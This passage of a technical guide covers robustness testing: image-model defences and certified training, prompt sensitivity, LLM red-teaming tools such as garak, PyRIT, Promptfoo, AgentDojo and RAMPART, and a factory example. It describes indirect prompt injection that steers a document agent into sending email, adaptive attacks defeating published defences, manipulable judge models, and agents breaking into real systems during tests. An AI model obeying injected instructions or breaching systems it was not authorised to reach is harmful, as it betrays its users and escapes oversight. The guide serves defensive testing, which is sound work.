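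These gains are on artificial corruptions, and a model's performance on those only weakly predicts its performance under unrelated real-world shifts. The port with the harbour camera would still need to test an AugMix model on its own hazy photographs.

### Cleaning and flagging inputs

Some defences process the model's inputs and leave the model unchanged. A preprocessing defence is meant to remove a perturbation before the input reaches the model, for instance by compressing the image as a JPEG, smoothing it or rounding its colours to fewer levels. A detector is meant to identify altered inputs so that the system can reject them. One simple detector runs the model on both the original and filtered input and raises an alarm if the two predictions differ. ART still includes both types of defence, and AdverTorch has several input filters.

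These defences are attractive because they need little or no retraining, but there is little good evidence that they work against a well-informed attacker. Pintor and colleagues' repaired attacks, for example, almost completely defeated both JPEG compression and a detector of unstable predictions.

RobustBench's maintainers exclude defences that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, so a filter's absence from the leaderboard doesn't mean it failed a test. The maintainers argue that such defences often only make gradient attacks harder to run, except those that come with a proof, such as randomized smoothing.

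Detectors also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary inputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but not if a person has to examine each one.

Filters can still be worthwhile against ordinary noise or attackers who don't know about them. They shouldn't count as protection under a white-box threat model unless they have withstood an attack designed to defeat them.

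### Certified training

Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often, but it does not make a network easy to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) gave a verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten images for their adversarially trained networks. They record the certified accuracy of these networks as approximately zero, although the networks may be robust on many of the images.

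Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a bound on the worst-case loss. An attack finds one bad perturbation, so its loss is a lower limit on the worst case. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a verifier's interval bounds to compute an upper limit. Training to reduce that upper limit produces networks with tight bounds, but the interval method is so loose that the model loses a lot of accuracy.

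Newer methods apply the intervals less strictly. SABR runs an attack, then calculates intervals only for a small box around the input it finds. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

loss = (1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × interval loss

If the attack loss is 0.5, the interval loss is 3 and τ is 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.75. This loss is no longer a guaranteed upper limit, but that does not affect the final proof because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

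Certified networks are easier to verify partly because they have fewer unstable neurons. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as much measured instability as those trained with a leading adversarial method.

Researchers had reason to doubt published rankings of these methods. Running a verifier on thousands of images takes a lot of computation, so many papers copied their competitors' results from earlier work. Those results came from different verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and the older methods had received less tuning.

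Mao and colleagues also found errors in how some programs handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values using the average and spread of the current batch. Some programs split a batch to save memory and then normalised each piece with its own statistics. Others changed the statistics between the clean and robust parts of the same update.

CTBench implements the methods in one library, with the same seven-layer network and verifier for all the certified methods. Mao and colleagues set the normalisation statistics once per batch. They also found that published settings often led to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, so they increased a penalty on large weights until performance on both was roughly equal. The table compares IBP with MTL-IBP.

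| Test | Method | Clean accuracy in CTBench | Certified accuracy, earlier paper | Certified accuracy, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 52.85% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 17.87% | 19.82% |
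| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

Better tuning helped the old method more than it helped the newer MTL-IBP, but MTL-IBP keeps a clear lead at small perturbation budgets. At 2/255, its advantage in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points. At 8/255, it fell from about half a point to 0.13, too little to matter, although MTL-IBP still has better clean accuracy. One of the networks Kaulen tested reached 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, so CTBench's scores are not an upper limit.

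Training for a guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy. With ordinary training, the same network is 91.27% accurate on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, the best adversarial method in CTBench has 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack, while MTL-IBP has 54.28% clean accuracy and is certified on 35.41% of images. Certified training loses almost no accuracy when the task is easy and the budget is small. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, MTL-IBP is 99.18% accurate and certified on 98.37%.

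Trying another certified method may not help with the hardest inputs. For perturbations of up to 0.3, all six methods tested failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 digits. If their failures were independent, all six would almost never fail on the same digit. CTBench covers only L∞ perturbations, and its certified models handled some corruptions of digits much better than an ordinary model did and others much worse.

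### Choosing a method

**Retrain against attacks** when someone has a reason to manipulate the inputs and a failure would be costly. A short calculation shows whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile. Let d be the points of clean accuracy lost, r the points gained under attack, and c the cost of a mistake on an attacked input relative to an ordinary one. Retraining pays off when the share of attacked inputs is greater than

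d / (d + c × r)

RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and a robust version with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust version is better when more than about 3.4% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful, the threshold drops to about one input in 2,900. This calculation ignores the cost of training and assumes real attackers stay within the tested attack budget.

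**Starting from a published robust model** makes sense when time or data is limited. Developers can load one from RobustBench's library with a single line of code, then adapt it to the new task. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robust starting models took the top three places when adaptation lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer. With 50 epochs of full training, the best robust starting model came ninth, behind models first trained in the ordinary way on large datasets.

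Short adaptation lowers accuracy. The best configuration with 50 epochs of full training averaged about 66% accuracy over all datasets and conditions, compared with 41% with five epochs and 43% when only the final layer was trained. Training only the final layer is still useful for choosing between candidates, because it predicted their ranking after full training better than the five-epoch runs did. These results apply to image models with 5 to 90 million parameters and small training sets.

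Data augmentation is worth adding when the likely problem is noise, blur or weather. It takes less compute than other forms of retraining and often doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, so most teams that train their own image model can try it first.

**Certified training** is suitable when someone needs a proof, the network can be small and the permitted changes are tiny. For a larger model, randomized smoothing may be more practical.

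Developers can **change the system around the model** when retraining would reduce accuracy too much, or when the problem lies outside the model. The port could fit the camera with a hood to reduce glare, compare the model's output with ships' radio signals, or send uncertain cases to a person. An online service can limit how many queries each user makes, which slows attacks that need thousands of them. The limit won't stop an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute model, so the developer should include that attack when testing the whole system.

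## What changes when the model is a language model or an agent?

Most of the measurements described so far need a perturbation set and a correct label, and a developer testing a language model often has neither. There is no agreed measure of distance between texts, since two ways of making the same request may have no words in common. For classifiers, TextAttack uses a list of permitted edits instead. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, over as many messages as they like, so no perturbation budget limits the search and no verifier can cover every possible input.

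The outputs are also open-ended. Software can check an image classifier's answer because the classifier picks a label from a fixed list, but a language model may write three paragraphs, and a person or another program has to decide whether they count as a failure. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth.

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, search the web or run code. Text that a tool returns enters the model's input along with the user's instructions, and the model may confuse the two. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* page uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that plant malicious instructions in data an agent may read, to make it take harmful actions. This is a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the agent.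 For example, anyone who knows a support email address can send instructions to an agent that reads the incoming mail. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

### Harmless rewording

A language model's results can also change when an ordinary user phrases a request differently, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a test by Cao and colleagues of Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023. The model scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 percentage points higher with the best. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. A team that compares two models with a single prompt may therefore choose the wrong one. A method called FormatSpread varies only details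 such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and shows that even these can affect results.

PromptBench, a 2023 library that its developers have since archived, was an early attempt to automate such tests. Its benchmark, PromptRobust, combines changes to a prompt's structure with changes to its style, according to *Brittlebench* (2026). *Brittlebench* also describes an argument for reporting a model's worst result over several paraphrases, because an average can hide the phrasings on which the model fails.

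More recent models still show the effect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions in several benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 28 models scored lower on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, one scored higher, and five had original scores within the range of their paraphrased scores. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrases, so the questions do not seem to have become harder as the researchers produced more of them. Some models may have seen the original questions in training, so part of the drop may reflect memorised answers rather than sensitivity to wording.

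*RoParQ* (2025) measured how much a model's accuracy varies between versions of the same question and found that larger models usually vary less, though some variation remains. In the older Llama 2 chat models, however, variation across prompts rose slightly from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. If the expected answer is "car" and the model replies "automobile", a program that looks for an exact match records a mistake, so any prompt that encourages synonyms appears to make the model worse. The paper covers seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking became more consistent.

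This probably explains part of the older results, but a developer can't always dismiss a formatting failure as an artefact. If another program reads the model's reply and accepts only "car", a reply of "automobile" breaks the application. A developer can collect ten ways real users phrase each request, score the replies as the application would, and report the lowest accuracy beside the average. CheckList's invariance tests work on the same principle.

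### How garak and PyRIT work

garak is a command-line scanner that tries many ready-made attacks on a model. NVIDIA publishes it under the Apache 2 licence, and it had reached version 0.15.0 by June 2026. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page divides the program into these parts:

- A **generator** connects garak to the model under test, whether it runs locally or behind a web service.
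- A **probe** supplies prompts that look for one kind of weakness.
- A **detector** examines the replies for signs of that weakness.
- A **harness** runs each probe with its detectors, and an **evaluator** turns the results into a report.

The paper *garak* (2024) adds "buffs", which modify a probe's prompts before the model receives them.

One garak probe asks the model for computer code, and a detector checks whether the replies refer to software packages that do not exist. Such a mistake is dangerous because an attacker could publish a malicious package under the invented name. By default, garak collects ten replies to each prompt, so a result of 840/840 means that the detector found no problem in 840 replies to only 84 prompts. Other probes hide invisible characters in the text, try to extract training data or test whether the model will support false claims.

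garak also has a dummy generator that always returns an empty reply. It fails only the tests that require an answer, so a good scan result does not show that a model is useful.

PyRIT gives security specialists components for building their own attacks. Microsoft describes most of these components as interchangeable. A dataset supplies the starting prompts, and converters change the prompts' form, for example by translating them, rephrasing them or placing the text in an image. A target receives the resulting prompts, a scorer evaluates the responses, and a memory database stores the conversation. An attack component, called an orchestrator in older versions of the documentation, coordinates the others.

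In an attack that runs over several messages, the score on one reply helps determine what PyRIT sends next. PyRIT can also target systems other than models. To test indirect prompt injection, for example, it can write a document to a storage account and then send a request to an agent that reads from that account. Version 1.0.0 appeared on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT* page.

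*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared the two tools with Giskard and CyberSecEval. garak had the broadest coverage, with more than 20 pairs of attacks and evaluation methods, compared with nine in Giskard. garak judged replies by matching strings of text, while PyRIT used a language model whose output included an explanation of each verdict. String matching is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can miss a harmful reply that is worded unexpectedly or flag a refusal that quotes a forbidden phrase. Both tools have changed a lot since the comparison, and NVIDIA now counts more than 120 vulnerability categories in garak.

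### Tools for applications and agents

Scanning the model alone can miss failures that come from an application's instructions, documents or tools. The table compares software that can test the model alone with software that tests the whole application.

| Tool | Developed by | Main use | How it judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and outside contributors | Scanning a model with ready-made attacks | Detectors for each weakness |
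| PyRIT | Microsoft | Building attacks, including long conversations | Language models, classifiers, custom code or people |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Comparing prompts and attacking applications | Detectors and a judging model |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | Writing evaluations of any kind | Text comparison, a judging model or custom code |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | Comparing defences against prompt injection | Completion of the user's and the attacker's tasks |
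| RAMPART | Microsoft | Testing one agent repeatedly during development | Tool calls, side effects and text in the reply |

Promptfoo separates what an attack is about from how it is delivered. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes plugins, which generate inputs for one type of vulnerability, such as exposure of personal data, and strategies, which determine the form of those inputs, such as an encoding or a gradual conversation. The tool sends the inputs to the application and evaluates the replies. If an attack fails, Promptfoo uses the earlier attempts to create another, and repeats this until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit.

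OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, which is now part of the company but remains open source under the MIT licence. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep supporting other companies' models. Teams that use it to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' should still keep their test cases and scoring rules open to inspection. They should also check where their data goes, because Promptfoo advertises that evaluations run locally but its attack generator relies on a cloud service.

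The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* tests much more than robustness. A developer supplies a dataset of tasks, a solver that runs the model or agent on them, and a scorer. The institute also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. It released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* on 26 September 2026. Inspect can run model-written code in a sandbox, a restricted environment separate from the rest of the computer, and can require approval before an agent uses a tool. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, so developers need to isolate the test environment from outside networks and real accounts.

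*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on agents that work with untrusted data. It provides simulated environments, such as an office workspace or a travel booking service, in which an agent carries out tasks while the data it reads contains injected instructions. Developers usually report the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during an attack, and the attack success rate. An agent that refuses to do anything has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but the first two figures show that it completes no tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* page offers the benchmark as a ready-made Inspect evaluation, with additions that its US counterpart made for a joint exercise.

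Microsoft released RAMPART on 20 May 2026, and version 0.1.0 is still its only release. It builds on PyRIT but runs under pytest, a standard program for testing Python code. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes PyRIT as a tool for security researchers exploring a finished system, and RAMPART as a tool for engineers still building one.

Suppose a company has an agent that summarises shared documents and can also send email. A RAMPART test of this agent would work as follows:

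1. The developer writes an adapter, a small piece of code that connects RAMPART to the agent.
2. RAMPART places a document with an injected instruction in the agent's storage.
3. It requests an ordinary summary that requires the agent to read the document.
4. An evaluator checks whether the agent tried to send an email.
5. The test fails if it did.

This injection test is RAMPART's only attack type so far, according to Microsoft's *Overview*. The same evaluator can also test for good behaviour, where sending an email is the correct action. RAMPART's term for such a test is "probe", which in garak means an attack.

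### How many trials are enough?

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, but developers can count an attempt in different ways. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the attacker gets 20 independent tries at each goal, the rate is 5% per try but 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, per goal. A rate from Promptfoo's repeated attempts, for instance, measures something different from a rate from a single pass through a list of prompts. A report should state how many tries the attacker had.

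A small number of trials can also miss a rare failure. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest rate that still gives it at least a 5% chance solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

After 100 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n trials without a failure, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If the true rate is 3%, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

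The trials also have to be independent. Ten replies to each of ten prompts make 100 replies, but if the model always reacts to a given prompt in the same way, they count as only ten trials. With zero failures in ten trials, the true failure rate could still be about 26%. Increasing garak's number of replies per prompt therefore can't replace testing a wider range of prompts. The limit also applies only to attacks like those tested, so a new method may succeed much more often.

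RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, such as the 80% in Microsoft's example. With ten runs, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time would still pass 38% of the time. An 80% threshold is also too low for serious attacks, because it allows an agent to send private data to a stranger in one run out of five.

Microsoft's *pytest Integration* page for RAMPART contradicts itself. It first states that any unsafe run makes the whole group fail, then that a threshold of 0.8 requires only 80% safe runs. At that threshold, a group with eight safe runs out of ten would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. A developer should check what the installed version does before relying on it.

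RAMPART counts technical errors, such as crashes, against the pass rate but leaves them out of the attack success rate. If seven runs are safe, one is unsafe and two crash, the pass rate is 70% and the attack success rate is 12.5% (one in eight).

### Errors by the judging model

Because people can't read thousands of replies, many tools have a language model decide whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges' verdicts with human labels on replies to adversarial prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they greatly overestimated attack success.

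The effect is strongest when real successes are rare. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and a judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless replies. The reported rate is

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 98% = 11.6%

Nearly six times as many attacks appear to succeed as really do. Some attacks make this worse by sending many variations of a prompt and counting a success if the judge flags any reply. If its errors are independent, the same judge would flag at least one of 20 harmless replies 88% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the results of Best-of-N, a popular attack of this kind, owed more to false positives than to real failures of the model.

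A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (11.6% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 2%. The error rates have to come from human labels on the same kinds of model, attack and reply, because a judge that works well on ordinary conversations may fail on the strange text that attacks produce. If a judge does no better than chance, it flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, so the denominator is zero and the true rate can't be recovered.

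An attacker can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adding text to a reply can raise its score, and that how well a judge resists this depends heavily on its model and instructions. Two teams can therefore get different attack success rates from identical replies even if only their judges' instructions differ. No defence tested was best on every measure.

These results don't necessarily undermine *Flaw or Artifact?*, which used judging models to show that rewording matters less than people thought. Recognising that "automobile" means the same as "car" is probably easier than deciding whether a long, evasive reply would help someone cause harm.

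Developers can rely less on a judge by checking facts wherever possible, such as whether an agent sent the email or deleted the file, which software can record. For replies that need interpretation, PyRIT can combine several scorers, for example by requiring both that the model did not refuse and that the reply contains violent content. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* also recommends human review of new or ambiguous cases. It is best to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, because reviewing only the flagged ones would not reveal the attacks the judge missed.

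### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers can defend language models and agents by training the model to ignore injected instructions, filtering the text that goes in or out, or restricting which tools an agent may use. Many of these defences do well against a fixed list of attacks, but the evidence that they work against attackers who adapt is much weaker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human effort to search for weaknesses in each defence, and their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where fixed attacks had always failed. The original tests had overestimated robustness because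 their attacks were too weak, as had also happened with image classifiers.

Newer defences are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examined leading defences such as PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had low attack success rates on fixed tests but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks. The 50% figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, and from the most successful attack on each defence, so it is not an estimate for all tasks. It does show that a defence can do well on a fixed test and still have serious weaknesses.

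The paper gives two reasons. Many defences judge each piece of incoming text separately, without checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. Defences based on adversarial training also tend to fail when an attacker uses a strategy that was not in the training examples.

An unsuccessful adaptive attack is not proof of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, also tested the method against PISmith, a program that improves its attacks by observing how the model responds. PISmith made no progress because the results of its attempts didn't show which ones were more promising. *RAISED* rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to attacks chosen in advance.

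Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the harm even when the model follows an injected instruction. If the document agent has no tool for sending email, an injected instruction can't make it forward private files that way, but the instruction might still make it write a misleading summary. Developers should therefore test what an attacker could achieve with the agent's tools, not just whether a filter detects suspicious text.

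Fixed collections of attacks also become less useful as people use them. Once a set of prompts is public, developers can train models to refuse those exact prompts, or train filters to recognise them, while small variations still work. Microsoft also describes product evaluations as "quick to go stale" because policies, tools and models keep changing. An agent that passed every test last month may now have a new calendar tool that gives strangers another way to send it text.

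Old attacks can still confirm that a repaired weakness has not returned. To find new weaknesses, a team needs people or programs that can adapt to the current defence. garak includes a probe that generates its own attacks, but NVIDIA calls the probe a prototype, and it relies on a modified GPT-2, a language model from 2019. PyRIT and Promptfoo can use newer models as attackers, and AgentDojo's environments accept new tasks, attacks and defences.

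## How is robustness testing built into development, and what evidence do laws and standards ask for?

A model that passed its robustness tests can fail them after retraining, a camera replacement or a library update, so a team has to repeat the tests. It can run a small set of quick tests on every change and save the attacks that need the most computation for releases. From December 2027, EU law will require makers of some AI systems to make them robust, but neither the law nor the published international standards specify how large a change to its input a model must withstand.

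### An invented team

The team and figures in this example are invented. The team builds a classifier for a factory that makes 20,000 metal jar lids a day, about 1% of them defective. A camera photographs every lid, the model labels it "sound" or "defective", and a machine removes the lids labeled defective.

Before training, the team and the factory agree on separate limits for missed defects and false rejects, because the two mistakes have different consequences.

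| Condition | Missed defects, at most | False rejects, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 2% | 3% |
| Any ordinary change, within its measured range | 4% | 6% |
| Attack on photographs of defective lids, L∞ budget 1/255 | 20% | No limit |

The team takes the ordinary changes it will test from the maintenance log. Lamps lose up to 30% of their brightness before anyone replaces them, vibration blurs photographs by up to three pixels, dust settles on the lens, and lids arrive at different angles. The team adds sensor noise and JPEG compression to the list and leaves out fog and snow. Its tools can't simulate the glare from wet lids, so it photographs 200 wet lids.

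The team includes an attack test because the subcontractor that coats the lids is paid for each one that passes, so it could gain by disguising defects. The subcontractor can alter only the lid, not the image file, so a patch attack is closer to the real threat than an L∞ attack. The team runs both, but sets no limit for the patch because workers would notice a printed mark. It uses adversarial training because an ordinary model would probably fail the L∞ test.

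**Quick tests on each change** use 600 photographs, 300 of which show defective lids. The team tests each photograph unchanged and altered in four ordinary ways, at three levels each, which takes 600 × 13 = 7,800 predictions. Ten steps of PGD on the 300 photographs of defective lids take 3,000 forward-backward passes. The team's graphics card can run 200 predictions or 100 forward-backward passes a second, so the tests take just over a minute.

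Because the sample is small, the team uses a looser limit and blocks a change if the model misses more than 18 of the 300 defects (6%) under any ordinary condition. A model with a true miss rate of 4% would exceed this limit between 3% and 4% of the time in each condition. A model with a true miss rate of 8% would pass about 12% of the time, but the larger test before release would probably catch it.

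**Full tests before a release** use 3,000 other photographs, including 1,000 of defective lids. The developers don't see these results during daily work, so they can't gradually tune the model to them.

| Test | Most work it can need | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary changes at five levels, plus unchanged photographs | 93,000 predictions | 8 minutes |
| PGD with 100 steps, five starts and two losses | 1,000,000 passes | 2.8 hours |
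| Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image | 5,000,000 predictions | 6.9 hours |
| Patch attack with 500 steps | 500,000 passes | 1.4 hours |

The total is a little over 11 hours, within the team's budget of 12 computing hours per release. The standard version of AutoAttack would not work because its DLR loss needs at least three scores and this model produces only two. The team uses cross-entropy and the plain difference between the two scores instead.

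### When a new version fails

Version 7 is in service when the team trains version 8.0 on 5,000 more photographs. The table shows the share of defects each version misses. The figures for 8.0 come from the quick test and the others from the full test.

| Condition | Limit | 7 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photographs | 2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Dimmest lamp | 4% | 3.2% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
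| Strongest L∞ attack | 20% | 17% | Not run | 23% | 18% |

Version 8.0 looks better on unchanged photographs but misses 27 of 300 defects in dim light, so the quick test blocks it. The engineers first ask the factory's inspectors to look at the dimmed photographs. The inspectors can still see the defects, so the test is fair. The cause is the new training photographs, which were all taken just after the factory fitted new lamps.

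The team adds randomly dimmed photographs to the training data. Version 8.1, trained on this data, passes the quick test but fails the overnight test, in which the full attack makes it miss 230 of 1,000 defects. The quick attack had found fewer failures because it used only ten steps from one starting point. The dimmed photographs had displaced some of the adversarial examples in each training batch. Version 8.2 restores those adversarial examples and passes every test.

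Version 7 stays in service throughout. The team could have released 8.1 by raising the attack limit to 25%, but a limit isn't a requirement if the team raises it whenever a model fails. If the factory decides that 20% was too strict, it can change the limit before the next test and record why.

Version 8.2 passed, but it missed 16 of 1,000 defects in unchanged photographs, and with a sample of that size its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.6%. To show with confidence that the rate is below 2%, the team would need more photographs or a better model.

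### Monitoring the model in use

About 200 defective lids go past the camera each day, and a model that misses 2% of them accepts four. An inspector who checks 200 randomly chosen accepted lids a day will find a defective one about every 25 days, which is far too slow.

The factory therefore sends 50 lids with known defects down the line in each shift and stops the line if the model misses five or more. If the model's true miss rate is 2%, this check stops the line needlessly in about 0.3% of shifts, or roughly once every 100 days with three shifts a day. If the miss rate rises to 10%, the check has a 57% chance of detecting the change in each shift. The team also plots the average brightness of the photographs, which needs no labels and can reveal a failing lamp before the model makes more mistakes.

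A runtime monitor works differently, by judging whether each individual prediction deserves trust. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to replicate two such monitors and adapted a third tool for the same job:

- **SelfChecker** compares the signals inside the network with those that the training data produced. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it checks point to a different label from the final answer.
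- **DeepInfer** works backwards from the network's output to conditions that the input should meet, then counts violations.
- **Prophecy** learns decision trees that separate the internal signals of correct predictions from those of mistakes.

Researchers reproduced SelfChecker's published result. On a CIFAR-10 network that mislabels 1,955 of 10,000 images, it flagged 1,251 of the mistakes (64%) and 239 of the correct answers (3%). The researchers could reproduce DeepInfer's main results on only two of its four datasets. DeepInfer's published code contained different scripts for the same job, results read from stored files, and two models whose names had been swapped. The researchers had to change the code to run SelfChecker on tabular data and DeepInfer on images.

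Pinconschi and colleagues then compared all three tools and rated DeepInfer best on average, but their counts undermine this ranking. They report that DeepInfer correctly flagged 3,938 mistakes by the CIFAR-10 network, which made only 1,955, and that SelfChecker caught 538 mistakes by a bank-marketing model that made 202. These errors do not affect the replication of SelfChecker on images, where the counts are consistent.

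As with detectors of altered inputs, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if mistakes were rarer. At SelfChecker's rates, a model that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 predictions would trigger 64 correct alarms and about 294 false ones. SelfChecker needed 32 minutes and about 43 GB of memory to analyse this small network. Pinconschi and colleagues expect such monitors to work mainly on inputs that resemble the training data. A new type of lamp could therefore cause both the model and the monitor to fail. For this reason, the lid factory relies on known defects instead.

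### Recording the results

Repeating a test run requires the library version and attack settings. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend recording where the robustness tool came from, the date of the run, the versions of other software and the tool's known limitations. The record should, in their view, also state whether anyone still maintained the tool, with the date and rule used to decide this.

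Part of the lid team's record might look like this:

| Item | Entry for version 8.2 |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Fingerprints of the model file and the 3,000 test photographs |
| Tool | Library name, source, release number and commit |
| Attack | L∞, 1/255, PGD with 100 steps, five starts, two losses; random seeds |
| Limit and result | At most 20% missed; 18% missed |
| Software and hardware | PyTorch version, other packages, graphics card |
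| Tool maintenance | Latest commit 40 days before the test; active under a 180-day rule |
| Not tested | Tampering with training data; lids from other factories |

Such details can go into an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that listing only a tool's name in this inventory is not enough. Keeping a container file, which packages the software environment, helps a team rerun the test after the original project is no longer available.

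### Shared infrastructure

Several US government and research projects provide software for this kind of work. They address different problems, from incompatible tools to lost experiment records.

**JATIC**, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, is a programme of the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* page describes defence testing as fragmented, with programmes building their own tools and few guarantees that the tools would work together. JATIC funds shared tools, including Kitware's NRTK. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* says JATIC is funded for fiscal years 2023 to 2029. Checkmaite lets analysts run JATIC tools on image classifiers and object detectors through a graphical interface, without learning each tool separately.

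The tools fit together through MAITE, a set of common interfaces. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five types of component:

- A **dataset** supplies single examples with their correct answers and other details.
- A **data loader** supplies them in batches.
- An **augmentation** changes a batch, for instance by blurring the images.
- A **model** turns a batch of inputs into predictions.
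- A **metric** compares predictions with correct answers.

If the lid team's model and a contractor's blur tool both follow MAITE, the team can connect them with little extra code and later replace the blur with dust. A type checker can confirm before the test that each component has the required functions and data types. It can't check whether a model takes pixel values from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, so scaling mistakes can still distort attack budgets. MAITE also has no standard way to build a whole test pipeline and, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges, no central place for records.

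**HEART** is IBM's selection of attacks from ART for defence testers, who may not want to choose among dozens of methods. It follows MAITE's interfaces and adds guides, metadata about each assessment and a front end that needs little programming, according to IBM's *Introduction to HEART*. IBM's *heart_library.metrics package* page describes a metric that returns clean accuracy, robust accuracy and average perturbation size, but the tester has to decide whether those figures are good enough.

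There is little public information about who uses these tools. OpenTeams says they are intended for testers in defence programmes, research laboratories, industry and universities. The clearest example of a specific use is a MITRE project listing, *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools*, which invites participants to use or evaluate the tools, but this is not evidence that weapons or intelligence programmes use them routinely.

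**Dioptra**, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps several people run and track experiments on one server. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design in which researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, the software also saves snapshots of the resources in each experiment and keeps a full history. NIST envisions a model's developers, its buyers and outside auditors running tests with Dioptra, but names no organisation that uses it in these ways. Version 1.1.0 has user accounts, but NIST lists access controls as "coming soon", so a developer and an auditor should be careful about sharing a server.

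The US Department of Energy has a similar service for the electricity industry. Its *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where electricity companies and their suppliers can upload models to be tested against attacks. Different models go through comparable tests, so a buyer can see which one resists attacks better and by how much.

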